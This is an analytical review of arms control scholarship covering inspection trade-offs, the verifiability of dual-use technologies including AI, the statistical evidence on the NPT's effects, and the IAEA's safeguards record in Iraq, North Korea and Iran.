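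Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to the trade-off. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, so the United States would not rely on its own monitoring. To be convincing, inspections had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security organisation that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked were to the palaces or the organisation's sites. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

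American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

Other historians of the case put more weight on sanctions. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on the recordings, argues that Saddam came to believe nothing he did would end them. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of relief, but none came. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, fled to Jordan and told inspectors about the old programmes. Iraqi officials then put boxes of hidden documents on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The new evidence made the inspectors more suspicious. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea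 of ending sanctions if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes a similar trap, in which confessing and denying both kept the sanctions on Iraq in place. She adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials, which made it harder to tell the truth even when they wanted to.

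These accounts fit different years. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that fear for the regime explains much of Iraq's behaviour in the later 1990s. Its own account is more convincing than the trade-off for the early years, because the papers Iraq was hiding then were about weapons it had already destroyed and had little to do with Saddam's bodyguards. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened, which is probably too strong. If Washington meant to keep the sanctions until Saddam fell, it had no reward to offer Iraq, and better inspections would not have changed that. The invasion also went ahead even though Iraq had readmitted inspectors in 2002.

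### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London capped the ships' size, total tonnage and gun calibre but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty knew that a small excess of tonnage might escape notice but expected to detect a large one.

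Aircraft were much harder to limit because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspections could have helped, and British and French officials both thought that Allied teams had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused because some of its military stocks had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw the shortages. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines from inspections.

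A rival explanation is that governments chose to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the conference records, where each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

They also mention that a ban on making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have avoided the problem. Like the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for plants making bomb material, it would have spared inspectors from distinguishing military from civilian use. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous, and the model does not cover bargains of this kind.

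The CIA recognised this trade-off in 1951, when it warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. In 1959 Soviet leaders accepted inspection in Antarctica, where they had no comparable secrets to protect, so they were not against it on principle.

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections on the ground. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors as well. By the time of the SALT I agreements of 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Negotiators dropped the inspections and limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves, which satellites could not reliably see. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse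 in 1964. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote, a freeze would have left it behind in numbers.

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, because crews could move the missiles at night on mobile launchers. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the demand when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in America. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have opened even Kellogg's cereal factory to inspection. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one missile plant on each side. A scanner at the Soviet plant could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

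The Soviet position also changed when political leaders around Mikhail Gorbachev decided that the armed forces were hiding disorder more than secrets. In August 1986 the chief of the general staff told the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", and the politicians outvoted him. The risk to Soviet forces was presumably the same as before, but different people were now judging it.

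Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War rivals together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important cases, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state. Finding out how common the trade-off is requires a wider sample, such as a later data set on 24 technologies.

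### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single actor. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that domestic disputes over treaties are mostly about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, they argue, a government could accept as much monitoring as its hawks wanted. This argument applies to hawks who worry about cheating, but not to those who want superiority and would reject even a perfectly verified treaty that denied it to them, or to arms manufacturers, who make money from the spending that the model counts as waste.

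The model is also of little use for understanding terrorists. A government can open every site it knows of to inspection without revealing a cult's laboratory, because it may not know the laboratory exists. Another state also cannot offer the cult better terms in return for admitting inspectors.

When an agreement has more than two parties, information can reach someone other than the inspecting state. Between the wars, Britain worried about what an ally would learn. In a treaty with nearly 200 members, a state must consider every rival that might see an inspector's notes. An international inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state is complying, but member states have to believe that nobody has infiltrated it. The inspections in Iraq gave them reason to doubt this.

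The terms of the bargain also stay fixed in the model until B acquires the weapon, so a deal that works once should keep working. But real agreements lapse, so a theory of when they begin and end has to include something that changes over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and expired in February 2026, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026).

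### Political upheaval as an opening

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, proposes that the change comes from domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make other governments less sure how a state will behave. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty makes arms control more likely and helps explain why some agreements have intrusive inspections and others almost none. Most political scientists expect such uncertainty to cause conflict instead.

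In the 2019 model, A knows exactly how tempted B is to cheat, but in the book A has to guess. If A thinks it 90 per cent likely, for example, that B is the kind of state that would cheat, a deal is not worth the trouble. If upheaval in B lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, a deal may be worth trying, but only with strict inspections, since B is still more likely than not to cheat. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

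Now suppose A starts from an estimate of 10 per cent. The two states can restrain themselves informally and save the cost of monitoring. If upheaval raises the estimate to 40 per cent, A will want something in writing, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports. This path is called hedging. (The percentages are again only illustrations.)

The INF Treaty is the main example of risking. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to discuss the unresolved issues, chiefly verification. Vaynman recounts that they disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Both governments still had doubts when they signed the treaty that December.

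An earlier doctoral thesis with the same title also provides statistical support. Vaynman (2014) analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes.

It is harder to show that uncertainty itself leads to agreements, because a new leader may also want different things. Gorbachev wanted to cut the cost of the arms race, and that may explain the INF Treaty better than American uncertainty about him does. The best test would be cases in which a new leader turned out to be no friendlier than the last and an agreement followed anyway. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. That is fewer than one a year, while a government changes hands somewhere in the world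 every few weeks, so most changes of leadership do not lead to an agreement.

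## Comparisons across many weapons and treaties

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked for the transparency–security trade-off across 24 weapon technologies, from rifles to cyber weapons. This is a much wider sample than Coe and Vaynman's three settings.

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so that alone cannot explain why states have limited warships but not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to distinguishability and integration. They judge distinguishability by how different the military and civilian versions look, whether manufacturers develop them separately, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. They score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on how many uses a technology has and how much each extra unit costs. Artillery,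 for instance, is widespread in armies but has few civilian uses apart from avalanche control.

These two dimensions correspond to the two conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model. Low distinguishability raises the minimum openness a deal needs, and high integration lowers the maximum a state can safely allow. A team checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could learn how to sabotage the production of other military drones, or pick up trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the dead zone.

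Five of the technologies changed so much that they have separate scores for an earlier and a later period, which makes 29 episodes in all.

| Zone | Easy to distinguish? | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Episodes with any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | Low | Best prospects, with whatever monitoring states prefer | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology until 1970 | 2 |
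| Detection constraint | No | Low | Modest prospects, usually with intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities | 6: nuclear, chemical, early biological, early rockets, early rifles, hypersonic vehicles | 3 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | High | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspectors | 16, including warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery, and drones until 2006 | 16 |
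| Dead zone | No | High | Worst prospects | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970, biological from 1953 | 1, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe rated how well each episode fits the theory's prediction. They rated 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

Whether states reached any agreement at all seems to depend mainly on distinguishability. They reached one in all 18 episodes where the weapon was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the other 11. Integration seems to affect mostly the kind of agreement they reach. For widely used weapons, negotiators either did without inspectors or restricted their movements. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel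 confined inspectors to certain zones.

Nuclear plants, by contrast, are isolated from most other military activity, so a state can open them to inspectors without exposing its army. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention any risk to military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

The count defines an agreement loosely, though. It includes supplier groups' export rules, which do not limit the members' own weapons, and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. After the First World War, Germany had to open its factories to Allied inspectors, but the firm Rheinmetall still made artillery by disguising the production as railway work.

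### Why rockets became easier to limit and drones harder

The technologies that changed zones are more informative than the totals, because some rivals negotiated over them both before and after the change.

In the early 1960s the same rockets carried satellites and warheads. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik on a modified intercontinental missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. In a 1962 estimate, American intelligence located the main Soviet space facilities but found that the civilian and military programmes shared them.

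The missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused, therefore had to cover the space programme too. According to Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix, each side would have declared its factories for missiles and space boosters, announced every launch and let inspectors look at the rocket beforehand. Each side would also have had to explain what each booster was for, so that neither could stockpile boosters and later turn them into missiles. American officials worried that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles might learn about warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences.

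By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles looked different and stood in different places, and by 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart. Space rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel, and needed days of preparation on well-known launch pads. Missiles went into hardened silos in remote areas, and later onto mobile launchers, and most used solid fuel so that crews could fire them at short notice.

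Coe and Vaynman had attributed the SALT limits, which needed no inspectors, to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead attribute them to changes in the rockets themselves. The two causes are hard to separate, because a silo helps a rival identify a military rocket only if the rival can see it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their appendix that improving satellites made the differences between military and civilian rockets easier to observe. Both changes were probably necessary.

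Anti-satellite weapons offer a clearer comparison. In the 1960s observers could usually tell a military satellite from a scientific one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. Spacecraft later became more versatile, and one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it.

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle, which American officials considered civilian. The Americans suspected that the Soviet Union would hide weapons on its own satellites. The talks stalled, yet in June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles. Two later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could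 verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk".

General hostility cannot explain why the same governments agreed on one weapon but not the other in the same year. They may still have had different reasons for wanting each weapon, but this contrast is the study's best evidence that technology matters separately from politics.

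Military drones also became harder to distinguish from civilian ones. When Israel used drones in Lebanon in 1982, almost the only civilian drones were hobbyists' model aircraft. From 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime restricted exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Cheap civilian models then spread through farming, construction and delivery, and armed forces could use many of them with few changes. By 2012 the regime covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, and states agreed on no new limits.

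The study counts this as strong support for the dead zone, but commercial interest may explain it better. Export rules do not require a state to admit inspectors to its factories, so fear of disclosure can hardly explain why these rules eroded. The United States pushed to relax them. Other members rejected most of its proposals in 2017, and in 2020 it acted alone to loosen its own rules.

### Problems with the scores

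Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies, chose the dates that divide the periods and rated the outcomes themselves, knowing how each case had ended. They published their coding rules and case studies, so others can check their judgments, some of which are open to challenge.

The most serious problem is that the theory puts chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 in different zones, although their scores are identical. Both are scored as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and widely used by industry. Chemical technology is in the detection zone, where the theory predicts intrusive inspections, and biotechnology is in the dead zone, where it predicts failure. These placements match what happened, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. If both technologies were in the same zone, one of the two treaties would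 fit the theory badly.

Some predictions are also hard to disprove. In the detection zone, the failed freeze of 1964 and the successful NPT both count as strong support, because the theory predicts an obstacle that states can sometimes overcome. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone even though the results list no attempt to limit them, while early rifles, which states had little reason to limit, count as neutral.

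The 29 episodes are not independent either. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe covered tanks, artillery, aircraft and helicopters, so one negotiation supplies evidence for several technologies. Vaynman and Volpe also assume all else is equal and leave out other causes, such as the balance of power and domestic politics. They could hardly have controlled for everything with so few cases, but the omission makes it impossible to tell from the scores how much of the pattern is due to technology.

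The coding stops at 2020 and counts long-range rockets as a success, but New START lapsed in February 2026 even though American and Russian missiles were still easy to tell from space rockets. Being able to check a limit evidently does not give states a reason to renew it. Missiles and space rockets may also become harder to tell apart again. China and Iran have both launched space rockets from mobile launchers, and the appendix notes concern that Iran could convert its space rockets into long-range missiles.

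### What the study implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", and they expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings. They think governments will refuse such access because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products.

The reasoning is plausible, but it applies the theory to a kind of technology that the data don't cover. The study includes only technologies that can be a weapon or carry one. It excludes components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support functions such as communications, and the means of production. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so a strict reading of their criteria would exclude most of it.

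Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason for the exclusion. Most of the excluded technologies would score as hard to distinguish and widely used, and the appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples. They judged that states had never seriously considered limiting these technologies because states had little to gain. Counting these technologies as failed arms control would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

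Many proposals for controlling AI start from chips, and the 29 episodes cannot show whether such controls would work. The two dimensions also do not measure whether a technology has a chokepoint. Nuclear technology scores as hard to distinguish as cyber weapons, but states control it largely through fissile material. Advanced chips also have few makers, but unlike enriched uranium, they are used throughout the economy.

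The claim that states have never agreed to limit computers is also doubtful. The study counts the Wassenaar Arrangement's export rules as an agreement on drones, and the same arrangement has long listed advanced electronics and computers. By that standard, both are covered by an agreement despite their dead-zone scores.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own. A victim can observe the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's code, though only after the damage is done. States have had some success with this approach in cyberspace. In 2015 the United States and China agreed to curb industrial espionage, and in 2021 UN members endorsed rules on state-sponsored cyberattacks, though these rules are not binding and nobody verifies them. States have never agreed to limit cyber weapons, although Russia repeatedly proposed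 disarmament treaties at the UN.

### Whether treaties change what states do

Even when states agree on a treaty, it may have no effect on them. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, as Danny Bressler notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. This is weak evidence that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited proliferation, because Kennedy's fear may have been exaggerated. Researchers have therefore compared states inside the treaty with states outside it.

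Comparing a treaty's members with non-members is misleading if the states that join are the ones that never wanted the weapons, a problem called the selection effect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons. These 90 sign the treaty and never start a weapons programme. The other 10 stay out, and 5 of them start one. The treaty would look effective even though it had changed nothing.

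Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* provides direct evidence of selection. Among the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, those with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which might lead them to seek the bomb, were less likely to ratify. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a total ban that opened for signature in 2017, is a more extreme case. Almost none of the treaty's supporters has access to fissile material, according to Rethink Priorities' *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*.

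But some states that join do care about nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Li also found that states expecting conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify a zone treaty. One possible reason is that the nuclear powers can promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of a zone.

### Statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have reached no consensus on whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). In six, the treaty was associated with less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or no significant relationship.

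Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to remove the selection effect, using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each state was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this likelihood and in other characteristics. If two states were equally likely to join and only one did, a later difference between them is more likely to come from the treaty. In the matched sample, non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

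In a companion piece, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler argues that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify. Some states join because they never wanted the bomb. Others want it but join under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stop them. In a third group, one government joins and a later one regrets joining but cannot leave without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it.

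Assigning states to the treaty at random could solve this problem, but that is impossible. Weapons programmes are secret, so their start and end dates are uncertain, and so few states have built a bomb that recoding a handful of events can change a study's result. Better records would help only a little, because even with perfect dates researchers would still not know what a state would have done without the treaty.

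Bressler still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far, because an unmeasured factor would have to be very influential to reverse it. By a rough calculation, if the treaty had no effect and only states with a hidden desire for the bomb ever pursued it, such states would have to be nearly six times as common among the non-members as among the members matched with them. That is a large difference for the matching to miss, though governments take great care to hide such desires. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that the treaty restrained some members, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Later data would add little, since almost every state has now joined and most of the few outside already have nuclear weapons.

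The treaty could also have an effect that comparing members with non-members would miss. Kaplow (2015) argues that the treaties and organisations a state joins reveal its preferences and can reassure potential adversaries. If a country's neighbours stop fearing that it will build a bomb, they have less reason to build one themselves, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Non-members would then pursue fewer weapons too, and the comparison would understate the treaty's effect. But a state can abuse this trust. States whose memberships suggest strong support for non-proliferation are less likely to face economic measures if they pursue the bomb anyway.

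Bressler also points out, without relying on statistics, that no state has built nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but other governments can use the inspections to decide when to impose sanctions or threaten force. Bressler concludes that the treaty has at least made proliferation more difficult and easier to stop.

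### Penalties and small groups

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) looked at treaties of every kind in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, according to an account the lead researcher wrote for Democracy Without Borders. Of these, 82 studies covering 53 treaties reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them.

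Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In every other field, including security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction, as team member Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, a provision for a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty. Poirier and Hoffman therefore tell policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that such mechanisms could make treaties more effective. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the plan for the review, already listed enforcement as a comparison to make, so the team probably did not find this pattern by trying many comparisons until one worked.

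The finding fits Coe and Vaynman's model. A penalty increases what a state could lose by cheating, so a deal can hold with weaker monitoring. But the penalty does little if nobody can detect the cheating.

Selection may account for part of the result, since governments that accept penalties in advance may have already meant to comply. It may also partly explain the finding that treaties negotiated among about five countries or fewer did better than those with hundreds of parties, because like-minded countries find it easier to form a small group.

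Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The studies found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. The convention itself seems a less likely explanation than differences between the countries that joined early and late, or in how they counted child labour. The overall result is a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough, but it is weak evidence about any one arms treaty. Studies can also fail to find a significant effect because the data are too sparse to show one.

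### Technologies with no treaty yet

For a new technology, the two dimensions are most useful for identifying the problem negotiators would have to solve. Vaynman and Volpe class hypersonic vehicles, which are fast and manoeuvrable, as niche but hard to distinguish. An agreement would therefore require inspections, but these would not be especially dangerous. The lack of an agreement is probably due more to governments wanting the vehicles than to the difficulty of inspecting them. Even governments that wanted to limit cyber weapons would have trouble checking compliance.

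The dead zone contains five episodes, none with a verified agreement. That is too few to prove that a limit is impossible. If states could reach a verified agreement for 45 per cent of such technologies, they would still fail with all five about one time in 20, even if the cases were independent. "Insurmountable" is therefore too strong a word for AI on this evidence, though the lack of any success is discouraging.

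A technology can also change zones. Armies put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which incidentally made them easier to tell from space rockets. Governments that wanted a verifiable limit could create such differences on purpose, for example by making military and civilian versions in separate factories. This would be expensive where the armed forces depend on cheap commercial products, as they do for small drones.

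Studies of whether treaties work offer less guidance, because they cover only the treaties that states concluded. The estimate for the NPT comes from a treaty with inspectors and a rare input to monitor, so it cannot show what an unverified ban on software would achieve. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for such a ban. The advantage of small groups also depends on who has the technology. A treaty among a few governments could cover most of the world's production of advanced AI chips, but dozens of countries can make or buy armed drones, so a treaty among five of them would not cover most of the supply.

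## The record of nuclear limits and inspections

Restricting access to materials is most likely to work for nuclear weapons, because their fissile material is hard to produce. Uranium is common, but only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms in it are uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate the two using their mass difference of about 1 per cent. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant needs thousands. Plutonium forms in reactors, but extracting it means dissolving spent fuel so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control.

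Making reactor fuel involves much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Starting from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an enrichment plant has to remove about 860 to make reactor fuel at 5 per cent uranium-235. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 130 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about 4 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the process. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel therefore has a head start, and one with uranium at 60 per cent has almost finished the enrichment.

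Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then compared its old production records with its remaining uranium and found no sign of a hidden stock. The scarcity of bomb material probably helps explain the low number, because producing it takes years and large plants, which gives other governments time to notice and apply pressure. But a determined state can overcome this obstacle even if it is poor, as Pakistan and North Korea did.

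### How inspectors keep the accounts

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use. A state declares its nuclear facilities and their designs, and reports how much material each one holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare the designs with the buildings, audit the records and measure a sample of the material. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement of it.

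Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to laboratories, where a single particle can reveal an enrichment level. In early 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant, which was supposed to be enriching to 60 per cent. Iran attributed them to an unintended fluctuation in enrichment.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) sets out the target for highly enriched uranium, which is for inspectors to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a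 month.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. By the books, 300 kilograms should remain, but inspectors measure 290. (The figures are invented.) Then:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 290 = 10 kg

A shortfall of 10 kilograms is 1.25 significant quantities, so somebody may have taken enough for a bomb. But if the measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent of the material passing through, roughly what the IAEA expects at such plants, that error is 80 kilograms. An alarm set at 10 kilograms would go off almost every other year with nothing missing. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, inspectors would have to set it at about 130 kilograms. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft from the books alone only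 if it reached about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

If the plant closed its accounts every month, the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors at large plutonium plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor exit routes. Few countries have plants like this. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, and a missing one is hard to attribute to measurement error.

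The threshold is open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. According to Moore, the agency is chronically underfunded, so member states treat the technical threshold as a political question about money.

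### What inspectors missed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working on enrichment, some in other buildings at the same nuclear centre. One of their methods used giant electromagnets. The United States had used this method for its first bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers. They also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to seize the inspected fuel and quickly make a bomb from it.

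Inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared and in practice had little access to anything else, so better measurement would not have exposed the secret plants. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states declare more and give inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it also reports uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice and can take environmental samples in places the state has not declared.

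With this access, the IAEA can sometimes conclude that all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

Material accounts were also no help against the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, because centrifuge parts contain no uranium and so are not recorded in them. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the 1980s his network of middlemen and workshops sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence tracked the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two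 months later and handed over items including drawings of a warhead.

Khan's customers could not easily have bought highly enriched uranium, so they bought the machines and know-how to make it. Controlling weapons by keeping the uranium scarce therefore depends on keeping the machines and know-how scarce too, and copying them is easier than enriching uranium.

### North Korea was caught and built the bomb anyway

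In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the plutonium was extracted. Inspectors' samples gave several different ages, which meant that North Korea had extracted plutonium more than once and might have more of it than it admitted.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production, with inspectors on site to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty a month later. The Security Council imposed no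 sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The inspectors' chemical analysis had worked, but the response failed. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, China shielded North Korea, and North Korean artillery within range of Seoul helped deter an attack on the reactor. Detection did fail for uranium, however. Outsiders did not know where North Korea had its centrifuges until it showed a plant to visiting American scientists in 2010.

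### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

A 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran then exceeded them, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60 per cent.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the uranium, so the accounting was reliable until then.

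Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in September on the inspectors' return, but Iran declared it void on 20 November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

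Inspectors next visited Iran at the start of June, when they went to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They reached none of the bombed sites, and Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, notes that Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting. By then they had not seen the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the target was one month.

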